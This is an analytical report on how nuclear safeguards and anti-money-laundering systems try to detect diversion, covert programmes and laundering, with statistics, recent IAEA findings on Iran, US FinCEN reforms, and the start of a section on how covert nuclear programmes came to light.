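The standard safeguards agreement aims at the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful use, but does not define "timely" or "significant". *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) recounts how expert advisers spent several years putting numbers on this aim. In 1977 they proposed values for the amount of missing material, the time allowed to notice it, and the probabilities of detection and false alarm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accepted the values as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, and later included them in its Safeguards Glossary.

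A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For uranium, the agency counts only uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises the share. A significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more) and 75 kg in anything less enriched.

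The *timeliness goal* is the target time for detecting a diversion. In the edition of the glossary that Cochran quotes, it is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials inside used reactor fuel, and a year for material that needs further enrichment or time in a reactor before it can be used in a weapon. These goals determine how often inspectors visit. The IAEA can relax them in a state where it has concluded that nothing is undeclared.

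### Why the accounts never balance exactly

Inspectors check declared material much as an auditor checks a warehouse. For each accounting period they calculate the *material unaccounted for*:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 590 kg. The material unaccounted for is 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. The plant may still not have diverted any plutonium, because each figure has some measurement error and plutonium sticks to pipes and tanks.

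The inspector therefore needs to know how large a discrepancy could arise by chance. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, the standard deviation of the yearly balance is 80 kg. When nothing is missing, the balance follows a bell curve centred on zero and exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg, 5% of the time. An inspector who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm therefore sets the threshold at about 132 kg.

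A real loss of 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, since errors are as likely to shrink the apparent loss as to inflate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be a further 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold:

reliably detected loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

| Plutonium missing over the year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
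| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | about 16 | 50% |
| 263 kg | about 33 | 95% |

The loss of one significant quantity (8 kg) raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to 6%, so a yearly balance at this plant would provide almost no protection against it. To detect such a loss reliably, the operator would have to reduce the measurement error from 1% to about 0.03%.

The example resembles a large commercial reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium. Cochran put the discrepancy at such plants at between 0.5% and 1% of what passes through them. At a pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of fuel a year, that is between half and one significant quantity of plutonium. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, and the discrepancy grows in proportion. But few such plants exist, and an ordinary power reactor receives its fuel in numbered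 assemblies, which inspectors can count.

### Seals, cameras and more frequent balances

Drawing up the balance more often makes smaller losses detectable. The plant in the example handles about 667 kg a month. If the error stays at 1%, the standard deviation for the month is 6.7 kg, and inspectors can reliably detect a loss of 22 kg within that month. That is a large improvement on 263 kg, but an honest plant now faces twelve tests a year. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the plant has a 46% chance of at least one during the year. Reducing that yearly chance to 5% requires a stricter threshold, which raises the reliably detectable monthly loss to about 28.5 kg.

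These figures leave out errors in measuring the stock still inside the plant, which has to be estimated for a monthly balance while the machinery is running. Frequent balances also help more with a sudden loss than with a gradual one. If an instrument always reads slightly low, its errors add up over the year instead of cancelling out.

Seals and cameras avoid much of this problem because they do not measure plutonium. Inspectors close a container with a seal that will show any tampering. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they can normally rely on the earlier measurement of the contents. Cameras record whether anyone has moved the container. A camera's failures have little to do with a weighing scale's errors, so the two work well together as independent checks.

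Suppose a store holds 400 sealed canisters with 2 kg of plutonium in each. Anyone who removes 8 kg has to open at least four. If an inspector examines 100 canisters at random, the chance of picking at least one of those four is about 69%, and with 175 it is 90%. These figures assume that the inspector always recognises an opened canister, but both are far higher than the 6% chance of detecting the same loss from the yearly balance.

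Inspectors call this kind of unbroken record *continuity of knowledge*. If a camera fails or a seal breaks, they have to measure the material again, which requires access to it.

### Looking for plants that nobody declared

Until 1991, the IAEA concentrated on declared material. It expected any secret programme to have links to declared facilities, where inspectors would notice them. Iraq's programme had no obvious links, and inspectors missed it, as the Belfer Center paper recounts. In 1997 the agency's governing board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. Each state decides whether to add it to its basic agreement, called a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

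Under the protocol, a state must declare its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, workshops that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment, as well as its nuclear material. A hidden plant needs supplies and skilled staff, so the wider declaration gives analysts more to compare with trade records, scientific papers and satellite images.

Inspectors can also ask for access at short notice, usually 24 hours, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. Each visit has a stated purpose, such as resolving an inconsistency, and the host may shield commercial secrets.

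During visits, inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths to collect dust. A laboratory then measures the isotopes in individual particles, which show how highly the uranium was enriched. Marvin Miller, a physicist whose review Cochran quotes, judged that this technique had dramatically improved the IAEA's ability to detect illicit highly enriched uranium at declared plants since 1995. But inspectors have to be in the right building to use it.

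Sampling the air over a wide area is much less promising. According to Miller, a centrifuge plant runs under vacuum, so leaks mostly draw air in and little uranium escapes. Miller estimated that a plant able to enrich about one significant quantity a year would probably use less than 100 kilowatts of power and occupy about 500 square metres, roughly the area of two tennis courts. A satellite can easily photograph a building that size, but an analyst needs a reason to look at it.

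Early notice of new facilities gives analysts some of those reasons. The original rule required a state to submit a new facility's design about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A revised rule requires this as soon as the state decides to build. Analysts who see construction can then check whether the state has declared it, and can treat an undeclared site as suspicious well before any nuclear material arrives.

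The IAEA once inspected similar facilities in much the same way in every state. Now it draws up a plan for each state, based on how that state could obtain material for a weapon. Russia and some other governments have objected that this leaves too much to the judgement of agency staff and could expose a state to forged evidence. The Belfer Center paper replies that outside information only helps inspectors decide where to go. If a tip names a location, they can visit it, and an innocent state has every reason to let them. This answer works well for tips about a particular place, but much less well for vague allegations, which no visit can refute.

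### What the "broader conclusion" means

Each year the IAEA reports its conclusions for each group of states. For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, it can conclude at most that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. For a state that also has an Additional Protocol in force, it may conclude that *all* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use if it has also found no sign of undeclared material or activities. The agency calls this the broader conclusion.

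By the IAEA's own count, 137 states had both agreements in force in 2024, and 75 of them received the broader conclusion, including Morocco for the first time. Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA, sets out the results for all 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards that year:

| Agreements in force, 2024 | States | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
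| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 61 | Declared material did; evaluation of the rest continues |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 1 | Nothing |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 14 | Nothing |
| Limited agreement, outside the NPT | 3 | Items under safeguards stayed in peaceful use |
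| Voluntary agreement, nuclear-weapon states under the NPT | 5 | No sign of diversion at ten selected facilities |

The 15 states without any conclusion have little or no nuclear material and are not under suspicion. They use an old version of the small quantities protocol, which exempts such states from most checks. The agency's board revised the protocol in 2005. The IAEA was still drawing conclusions about states with the old text in 2023, but it explained in a document for its 2025 general conference that it could no longer do so.

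The figures for 2025 are almost the same. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), a response to the IAEA's annual safeguards report, says that 75 states received the broader conclusion and that the evaluation continues for 63 others. Ukraine again did not receive it, because the war prevents inspectors from verifying some of its nuclear material. But the IAEA found nothing there to suggest a weapons programme.

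A finding of "no sign of undeclared activities" is reassuring only if inspectors would probably have detected such activities. Suppose one state in 100 has a hidden programme. If inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting a programme, a state where they find no sign of one still has about a 0.1% chance of hiding one. If they have only a 10% chance of detecting it, that figure is 0.9%, barely below the initial 1%. The broader conclusion does not include a detection probability, so an outsider cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

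### Why hidden plants have no agreed detection probability

Statisticians can calculate a detection probability for missing plutonium because an operator can measure the same sample many times and see how much the results vary. No such experiment exists for undeclared plants, and inspectors can't count the ones they miss. The IAEA can't test its analysts by building a fake enrichment plant in a foreign country, the way testers can send a DNA supplier a fake order. The odds of finding an undeclared plant also differ greatly between states, depending on how much access the government allows and whether a foreign intelligence service passes on a location.

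The historical record supports only a very rough estimate of how often inspections promptly expose a violation. The Belfer Center paper discusses five states that violated their safeguards agreements: Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria. By its account, inspections exposed the violation promptly only in North Korea. That is a rate of 20%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. The true rate may be lower, because the list omits any undiscovered programme, but it could be higher today, since none of the five states had an Additional Protocol in force when its programme came to light.

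Analysts can also estimate the chance of detecting a secret programme by listing the steps it would need and judging how likely each is to attract attention. If there are four steps, each with an independent 20% chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. That falls to 34% if the chance at each step is 10%, and rises to 76% if it is 30%. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on guesses about the individual steps. Independence is also doubtful, because a government that keeps one step secret is probably good at keeping the others secret.

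This method is more useful for comparing options than for estimating the overall probability of detection. An analyst who can't say whether that probability is 34% or 76% may still be fairly sure that one more visit to a centrifuge workshop would raise it more than one more visit to a mine. In its planning for each state, the IAEA uses possible routes to a weapon in this way to decide where inspectors should spend their time.

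### Critics and defenders

Cochran presented his paper at a 2005 conference held by King's College London and the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), a US research group. His main complaint was that the IAEA inspected too infrequently to detect a diversion in time. The IAEA estimated that a fully prepared state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, yet its timeliness goal for detecting their diversion was one month. Tight budgets and resistance from member states kept inspections even less frequent than that goal required.

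Cochran did not think a faster alarm would solve the problem, because even ten days is too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or for IAEA staff to write a report and the board to send it to the UN Security Council. He also recalled an earlier argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too large. On that view, the 263 kg loss in the worked example would be more than 260 significant quantities instead of 33.

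The Belfer Center paper concedes that timely detection "will always be very difficult, if not impossible" where a state already has separated plutonium or centrifuges. But it argues that safeguards influence governments long before any diversion. A government may never start a weapons programme if it expects to be exposed, and it has less reason to want one if it trusts its neighbours' accounts. North Korea is the only state to have violated the NPT and acquired nuclear weapons, but the paper does not regard that as a failure of safeguards, since inspectors had quickly found the discrepancy.

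That record is encouraging, but safeguards do not fully explain it. War ended Iraq's programme, Israel bombed Syria's reactor, and Libya gave up its programme in secret negotiations with the United States and Britain. Nobody knows how many other governments inspections deterred. Cochran's statistical objection is hard to dispute, but it applies to the few plants that process plutonium or uranium in bulk, whereas a state with one small research reactor has little material to lose track of.

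Both sides agree that the IAEA has too little money. The Belfer Center paper puts the agency's annual safeguards budget at a little over 3% of the New York City Police Department's budget. Routine inspections of declared material use much of this money, leaving less for finding hidden plants. The paper therefore urges governments to share intelligence and export data with the agency. Inspectors can then go inside a suspect building, which intelligence services usually cannot do openly.

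### What the IAEA can verify in Iran

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and inspectors have not seen the damaged ones since. The IAEA's June 2026 report to its board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, lists 22 declared facilities. The attacks hit eight of them, including a reactor still under construction and seven facilities that had contained nuclear material, and thirteen escaped damage. Iran says the attacks also hit the remaining one, an enrichment plant at Isfahan.

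Inspectors have never visited the Isfahan enrichment plant. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan.

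By November 2025, after the attacks, the IAEA had resumed inspections at many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). It stopped all inspections when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in early June. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), a joint statement by four Western governments, reports that Iran allowed no access to any facility in the period before the September board meeting. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Bushehr was again the only place inspected in the quarter before the November meeting.

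Because of its earlier inspections, the IAEA can say in detail what it has lost track of. It estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of this 60% material, which would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The agency cannot say where it is now or how much survived the bombing. In March 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, believed a significant amount was in the Isfahan tunnels. Satellite images had shown vehicles moving regularly around an entrance, but they can't show what was inside them.

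Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. Inspectors have had no access since then to the workshops that make and test centrifuges, so the agency has no current inventory of Iran's centrifuges. The agency says it can give no credible assurance about undeclared activities until Iran applies the protocol again. Iran is also the only state with a comprehensive agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not follow the revised rule on early design information.

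None of this proves that Iran has diverted anything. The IAEA made a weaker claim when it told Iran in January 2026 that it could not rule out diversion without reports and access. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards legally untenable and impracticable. The four Western governments answer that no technical obstacle remains and that inspectors have long been ready to return. The IAEA called the situation unprecedented, and Grossi has said throughout that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility, but the agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend its obligations.

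In a separate dispute that predates the bombing, inspectors found traces of uranium at sites that Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material and activities broke its safeguards agreement. The board then gave Iran almost 15 months to change course before reporting the matter to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, the first such report on Iran in 20 years according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). This long delay after a formal finding supports Cochran's doubt that a quicker alarm would be enough.

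The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said later that month that the country would accept verification only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. The Security Council is unlikely to compel verification, because Russia and China voted against the referral and either can veto a resolution.

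## How do banks search for money launderers, and what does it achieve?

Money launderers disguise the proceeds of crime as lawful income. Banks look for them among hundreds of millions of customers, whereas nuclear inspectors check fewer than 200 states, all of them known. Banks also seldom learn whether they judged a customer correctly. The US Congress laid the foundations for this search in 1970 with the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to keep records and report certain transactions to the government.

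The rules are now similar in most countries because governments follow the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 group of rich countries created in 1989. FATF cannot make laws, but it assesses how well each country follows its recommendations.

### From identity check to police file

When a customer opens an account, the bank checks their identity. If the customer is a company, the bank also asks who its beneficial owners are, meaning the people who ultimately own or control it. Without this step, an offender could hide behind a shell company, which exists mainly on paper.

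Software then monitors the customer's transactions. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) describes how this works, based on 63 interviews with compliance staff, regulators, police and other experts. Most of the software produces an alert when transactions match patterns that banks associate with crime. Some of it also compares a customer's transactions with that customer's usual behaviour.

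Large banks sort alerts in several stages. Junior staff, often new graduates in offshore offices, handle them first, and one former investigator compared the job to "drinking from a fire hose". Difficult cases go to specialists, many of whom used to work in the police, the military or intelligence. An investigator can dismiss the alert, ask colleagues to re-examine the customer, or file a suspicious activity report.

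The report goes to the country's financial intelligence unit, a government office that collects such reports and passes them to the police. The American one is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. A US bank normally has 30 days to file after it first notices the suspicious activity, and must not tell the customer that it has filed. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies with access to the tool for searching its database of reports.

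Investigators can also start a search. If they have credible evidence against someone, FinCEN can ask banks across the country whether that person has an account. In fiscal year 2025 it made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses, about nine per subject. These searches begin with a suspect, so they avoid most of the base-rate problem and produce no alerts about other customers.

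### Reports that need no suspicion

A US bank must file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect a crime or an attempt to avoid the reporting rules. It must also file a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not it suspects anything.

FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million currency transaction reports in fiscal year 2025. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for currency transaction reports in 1972 and has never raised it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, calculates in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if adjusted for inflation. That adjustment would have cut the number of currency transaction reports by at least 90%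 in every year since 2014.

Law enforcement agencies never look at most of these reports. Through FinCEN's portal, they accessed about 5.4% of the roughly 167 million reports that institutions filed from 2014 to 2023. That figure excludes agencies that download the reports into their own systems, but when GAO counted both routes for 2023 alone, agencies had accessed less than 3% of the ten years' reports. GAO concluded that FinCEN could reduce the burden on banks without making the reports less useful to law enforcement.

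An obvious way to avoid a report under a fixed threshold is to make several smaller payments. Congress therefore made structuring an offence in 1986, even when the money is lawful. In guidance issued with four other regulators, FinCEN (2025) defines structuring as conducting cash transactions in any way to avoid a report, regardless of the amounts or the number of banks or days involved. But the offence depends on the customer's purpose, which a bank can only infer, and under the guidance, payments close to $10,000 are not enough on their own to require a suspicious activity report. A reporting threshold for large computing jobs would raise the same difficulty of inferring purpose.

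### How many alerts lead anywhere

Banks use the term "false positive rate" for the share of alerts that their investigators dismiss, though statisticians would call this the false discovery rate. Redhead puts it at about 70% to 95%, based on several industry sources, including surveys by consulting firms. Redhead's interviewees most often quoted 80% to 90%.

Between 2% and 10% of alerts become suspicious activity reports, according to Redhead's interviews. The share depends heavily on the type of business. A survey by the accounting firm EY found that it was 14% in retail banking, 5% for corporate customers, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in capital markets.

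The police can use few of these reports straight away. Europol, the European Union's police agency, found in a 2017 survey that about 10% were likely to have immediate investigative value. Former senior police officials whom Redhead interviewed for a 2019 study put the share at 1% to 2%. The table applies these estimates to 1,000 alerts.

| Outcome | Out of 1,000 alerts | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
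| Investigators dismiss the alert | 700 to 950 | Industry surveys and interviews |
| The bank files a report | 20 to 100 | Interviews, mostly with compliance staff |
| The report is of immediate use, if 10% are | 2 to 10 | Europol's survey |
| The report is of immediate use, if 1% to 2% are | 0.2 to 2 | Recollections of former police officials |

All these estimates are weak. An alert counts as false when an investigator dismisses it, so alerts about launderers who fool the investigator are counted as false. The police figures are partly guesses, because police forces rarely trace what happens to a report, and the figures leave out reports that become useful years later. The estimates in the last two rows also assume that reports prompted by software are as useful as the average report. Several police officers and regulators told Redhead that software-prompted reports are less useful than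 those prompted by bank staff.

Redhead's interviewees estimated that when an employee notices something odd and raises an alert, the case leads to a report 50% to 60% of the time. The employee has usually ruled out the obvious innocent explanations by then. But nobody knows how many launderers employees miss, and no employee could watch every payment at a large bank.

The false positive rate, meaning the share of innocent transactions that are flagged, is much lower than the share of alerts that are false. Redhead estimates that fewer than 0.005% of monitored transactions, or one in 20,000, lead to a report. If 2% to 10% of alerts become reports, the software flags at most about 0.25% of transactions, so it flags no more than about one innocent transaction in 400. Most alerts are still false because offenders are so rare.

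### What police do with the reports

Suspicious activity reports grew from just over 60,000 in 1996 to 280,000 in 2002 and 1.7 million in 2014, according to Judge and Kashyap's *Anti-Money Laundering*. The 4.8 million reports in fiscal year 2025 average about 13,000 a day. Judge and Kashyap give 3.6 million for 2022 and FinCEN gives 4.3 million, but both series show a clear upward trend.

Federal investigators use the reports that banks file. GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 72% had used the reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. This is one of the stronger pieces of evidence, because the sample of more than 5,000 people represented the agencies as a whole. FinCEN's 2025 survey is weaker evidence. About 1,400 users replied, and 91% of them called the data valuable for detecting or deterring crime, but FinCEN warns that low response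 rates may limit the survey's usefulness.

In almost 89% of the criminal investigations that the US tax service, the IRS, opened in fiscal year 2025, the main subject appeared in at least one bank report. But only 11.7% of investigations began with a report. Bank reports thus seem more useful for investigating existing suspects than for finding new ones.

The 89% probably overstates the value of the archive. In about 67% of investigations the main subject appeared in a currency transaction report, but any business that handles a lot of cash, honest or not, will appear in many of those. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for similar taxpayers who were not under investigation, so we don't know how much information the filings added. The 11.7% probably understates the filings' value, since a report that arrives halfway through an investigation may still change its course.

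### What the system costs and recovers

Figures for compliance costs usually come from a survey by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services and so has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Judge and Kashyap, its estimate of worldwide spending on financial crime compliance was $274 billion in 2022, up from $214 billion in 2020. The total also includes work other than the search for launderers, such as enforcing sanctions, and banks often can't separate the two in their accounts.

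Redhead used an earlier edition of the survey, which estimated $180.9 billion for the main markets. Another LexisNexis survey suggested that about 30% of such spending went on monitoring and reporting, which gives roughly $54 billion a year. Most of the money pays for staff. One specialist at a software vendor estimated that more than 90% of the cost of an alert comes from handling it, so to save money a bank has to produce fewer false alerts or dismiss them faster.

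Authorities recover very little illicit money, according to the available estimates. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that they captured 0.2% of illicit money flows, and the highest estimate that Judge and Kashyap found, from Europol in 2016, was 1.1%. Authorities know how much they seize, but the total laundered is mostly conjecture. A widely quoted estimate puts it at 2% to 5% of the world's economic output, or about $800 billion to $2 trillion a year.

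Even an accurate seizure rate would be hard to interpret, because a system that deterred most laundering might have little left to seize. The share of money seized is also not the same as the chance of catching a launderer. If that chance were also about 1%, the inspection formula implies that a launderer would have to stand to lose more than 99 times the potential gain to be deterred. A long prison sentence might be a large enough loss for some people, but fines probably wouldn't be for a company that treats them as a business expense.

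Authorities do much better when a victim reports the crime. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program helps people and companies recover money lost to online fraud. In fiscal year 2025, victims reported losses of $362.6 million to the programme, and foreign partners froze $182.2 million of it, about half. Victims can identify the payment, so nobody has to find it among millions of others, but most laundering has no victim who will report it.

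### Why banks report too much

A bank risks a large fine if it fails to report a launderer, but loses only the cost of writing the report if it files a useless one. Redhead quotes the intelligence scholar Michael Herman's remark that "underestimation is less readily forgiven than overestimation". US law also protects banks from liability to customers for filing reports.

Suppose a report costs $500 to prepare, and failing to file one that later proves important costs $5 million. The bank then saves money by filing whenever the chance that the report will prove important exceeds one in 10,000. It could act sensibly and still send the police thousands of useless reports for every useful one. These amounts are invented, but regulators do impose fines for failures in monitoring and reporting. A law firm's analysis found that such failures accounted for 22% of regulatory fines in the United States,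 Europe and the Asia-Pacific region between 2015 and 2020. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025.

Defensive reporting may not explain all of the growth in reports. Judge and Kashyap point out that banks would also file more if fraud had increased or their software had improved, and that the available data can't separate these causes. They cite limited evidence that the volume of reports has become counterproductive, but better software might one day extract useful information from many weak signals.

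Banks might still learn which reports to leave out if the police told them, but the police seldom do. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) found that agencies gave banks some feedback, but not regularly or broadly. Congress called for more routine feedback in a 2020 reform of the law. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that part of the problem was that police agencies usually don't record whether a report was useful. FinCEN therefore has little feedback to pass on to banks.

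The lack of feedback makes laundering much harder to detect than card fraud. As one specialist told Redhead, "launderers don't leave a calling card". Banks base their rules on supposed patterns of laundering that nobody has properly tested. Rules that cover many kinds of laundering also flag a lot of innocent activity, while narrow rules miss most offenders. Some firms make this worse by never changing the software's default settings.

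A scheme may also involve several banks, each of which sees only its own part. US banks are allowed to share information with each other to identify laundering or terrorism, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so. But only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports, 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing in fiscal year 2025.

Redhead would prefer a single system that monitors payments across many banks, probably run by the public sector. This would reveal patterns that no single bank can see, but it would also let one organisation examine nearly everyone's payments, which is mass surveillance. Banks could instead compare their records in encrypted form, although they would not learn what laundering looks like from the comparison.

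### The case against the system and the case for it

Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia University, and Anil Kashyap, an economist at the University of Chicago, consider the American system complicated, expensive and far from effective. They say Congress usually adds duties after a scandal or attack and rarely removes any.

Some of their best evidence comes from offenders the system missed. In 2009 the IRS offered reduced penalties to taxpayers who admitted to secret offshore accounts. More than 100,000 people came forward under this and related schemes, and they paid over $11 billion in tax, interest and penalties. An amnesty is one of the few ways to count missed offenders, but it gives only a minimum, because many will have stayed silent. These people were tax evaders, not necessarily launderers of drug money, but they had all hidden money from a system designed partly to find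 it.

Leaked documents support the same conclusion. The Panama Papers, more than 11 million files from a Panamanian law firm, led to investigations in over 80 jurisdictions and the recovery of at least $1.36 billion. In 2020 reporters obtained more than 2,500 FinCEN documents, most of them suspicious activity reports, which revealed serious weaknesses in the controls of five of the largest global banks. That leak also showed that FinCEN's database can endanger the privacy of the people named in it.

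Defenders reply that the system's value lies in how the reports are later used and in the crimes it deters. Judge and Kashyap accept much of this, and have no doubt that the system helps to deter crime and is better than none. They also describe an unplanned benefit. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, FinCEN examined 7,000 bank reports and found 454 that described transactions linked to Russian oligarchs, senior officials and people under sanctions. Governments could then enforce the sanctions more effectively.

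The GAO survey and the tax investigators' figures are good evidence that investigators later use the reports. The evidence that reports deter laundering is much weaker, because nobody has measured how much laundering would take place without them. Neither argument shows that banks need to file 4.8 million reports a year. An investigator with a suspect can often get the same information by asking the banks directly, if they have kept the records. Reports add something when they lead to a suspect nobody was looking for. They began about one in ten of the tax investigators' cases in fiscal year 2025, and a reform that reduced reporting should try to preserve these leads.

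Judge and Kashyap recommend a review of the whole system. They believe the system could find more crime at little extra cost before it has to sacrifice civil liberties or people's access to bank accounts. That seems plausible because police open so few of the cash reports, but Judge and Kashyap cannot say how large the improvement would be.

### Small sums and lone attackers

The attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to add detecting terrorist financing to the system's aims. A money launderer already has the proceeds of a crime and needs to explain where they came from. Someone who finances terrorism, however, may use lawful wages or donations to pay for a crime that has not happened yet, so the bank has no criminal income to notice.

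Lone attackers are the hardest to notice because they have nobody to pay. If an attacker buys ordinary goods with a salary, the account looks like anyone else's, and the sums may be too small to require any report from a US bank. More sensitive software would also flag a very large number of innocent customers who make the same purchases.

FinCEN reports that 15.1% of the FBI's active international terrorism investigations were linked to a suspicious activity report or a cash report in fiscal year 2025, compared with 47.6% of investigations in its programme against organised drug crime. The subjects of the terrorism investigations appeared in 636 suspicious activity reports, about one in every 7,500 filed that year. Some other reports may have concerned terrorists the FBI was not investigating. The figures don't separate lone attackers from organised groups, but they fit the expectation that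 bank reports reveal less about terrorism than about crimes committed for profit.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The US government is now trying to reduce low-value reporting. FinCEN (2025) published new guidance in October 2025 and said the Treasury wanted to direct compliance work towards the most significant threats. Under the guidance, a bank does not have to review a customer separately after each report to see whether the suspicious activity has continued, or document a decision not to file a report. Dismissing an alert therefore takes less work, although a bank that dismisses the wrong one still risks a fine.

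In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule that would reduce that risk. According to its *Fact Sheet* (2026), FinCEN would generally take enforcement action against a bank with a properly designed programme only if the bank's failure to carry it out was significant or systemic. FinCEN would also consider whether the bank had given the police highly useful information. These changes would address the main cause of over-reporting, but the government can reward useful reports only if the police record which reports were useful. *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, notes that the essential structure of banks' programmes would stay the same. FinCEN had not issued a final rule by early December.

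PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was also considering higher thresholds for both kinds of report, and might take into account how long a bank has known a customer. GAO's figures suggest that raising the cash threshold would remove many reports that nobody reads. The case for exempting long-standing customers is weaker, because they can also start laundering money.

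In November 2026 FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border transfers than current rules cover, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. But it kept a stricter rule for parts of the south-west border, where money services businesses must report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) notes that the latest version covers selected postcodes in Texas and New Mexico instead of whole counties. A rule this narrow affects far fewer people than a lower national threshold would.

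Other changes could make offenders harder to find. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from reporting their beneficial owners to the government. Congress had made a register of these owners central to its 2020 reform, after FATF identified poor ownership information as a major gap in American defences.

Banks still have to ask companies who owns them. A rule proposed in November would confirm that they don't have to ask again each time the same company opens another account, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). The rule would also specify what banks must find out about each owner and let them ask for more where the risk is higher. But there is no government register of US companies' owners, so banks have one less source to check the answers against.

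*Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reports that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and two other international bodies found that the United States falls short in combating money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation.

The European Union is centralizing supervision through laws it adopted in 2024. These created the Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt, which began work in July 2025 and is due to supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial institutions directly from 2028. The laws also set common rules for banks across the union from July 2027 and limit cash payments to businesses to €10,000. A common supervisor should make it harder for launderers to seek out the country with the weakest checks, but it will not by itself give banks feedback on which of their reports were useful.

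## How have covert programmes and lone attackers come to light?

DNA suppliers, nuclear inspectors and banks miss an unknown number of offenders. Nine well-documented cases suggest why official checks fail and who notices the offenders instead.

### Four nuclear programmes

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly enriching uranium and running reprocessing experiments, with some of this work done at Tuwaitha in buildings that its agreement with the agency did not cover. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, reports that the United States discovered the programme just before the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors learned how large it was only after Iraq's defeat, when they had much wider access and help from an Iraqi defector.

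North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. It then told inspectors that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. Inspectors had been in the country for only a few months when the IAEA's measurements of samples indicated that North Korea had done so several times and might have more plutonium than it admitted. US satellite images supported the finding.

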